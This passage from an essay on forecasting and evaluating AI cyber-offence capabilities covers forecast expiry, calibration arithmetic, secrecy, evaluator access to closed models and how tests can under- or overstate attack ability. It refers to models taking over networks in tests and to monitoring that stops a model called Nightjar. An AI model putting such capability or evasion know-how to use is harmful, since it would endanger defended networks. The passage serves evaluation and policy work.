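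Three months is a guess, but two cases from 2026 give some guidance. Within eight months, the finding that Claude Mythos could not reliably attack well-defended networks was out of date as a guide to what AI could do, and the AI Futures Project replaced its August forecasts in November. Statements about what AI can't do also need earlier expiry dates than statements about what it can. If a model has taken over a network in a test, that remains true whatever later models do, but "fails when a security team is watching" may stop being true with the next release.

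The Federation's question about timing also applies here. A ministry that must decide in February whether to pay for network monitoring can't wait for June. It would have to act on the 45 per cent and the evidence that, for now, monitoring stops Nightjar.

### Objections

**Secrecy.** Agencies can't publish forecasts that would reveal their sources, but they could score them internally and give only the totals to a legislative committee. They could also publish later, as the Canadian division's case shows. It published nothing while it was making its forecasts, and Mandel and Barnes later released results with the sensitive details removed. Scoring forecasts about a secret weapon is harder, because the true answer may stay hidden for decades. Forecasts about public events can stand in for secret ones, as the June question does for Nightjar, but an analyst who is good at predicting what will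 become public may still misjudge what remains hidden.

A poor result over ten forecasts is weak evidence that an analyst is badly calibrated. If a perfectly calibrated analyst rates ten claims at 70 per cent, five or fewer will come true about 15 per cent of the time by luck alone. With 50 claims, the chance that half or fewer come true drops to about one in 400. A small AI team could reach 50 within a year or two by writing several short-term questions about each important claim. But forecasts about the same model tend to be right or wrong together, so 50 of them may provide much less information than 50 independent forecasts. A team that knows its forecasts are being scored will also be tempted to write easy questions, so somebody else should write at least some of them.

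Evaluators can run an open-weight model freely, but to test a closed one they need the developer's permission and often its help in switching off safeguards. The developer could offer access late, limit the tests or ask to see the results first. Evaluators who expect to need access again have a reason to soften their criticism, which makes them partly interested sources too. A legal right of access would help most. Until one exists, evaluators should report how long they had for testing, which version they tested, what they asked for and didn't get, and whether the developer could change the text.

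**Tests that miss what skilled users can do.** A model's score depends on the tools, instructions and computing budget that the testers give it. Criminals or spies with more patience may get more out of the same model, so the testers' failure to make it complete a task doesn't show that it can't. Evaluators can reduce the problem by giving a second team the same model and by reporting results at several budgets. If the success rate is still climbing at the largest budget, the testers haven't reached the model's limit. Tests can also overstate the threat, since many leave out the defenders who would be watching a real network. In the invented case, "four of ten with two weeks' work, on a network nobody was watching" is more useful to a reader than "the model has a 40 per cent success rate", which would underestimate some attackers and overstate the risk to most targets.
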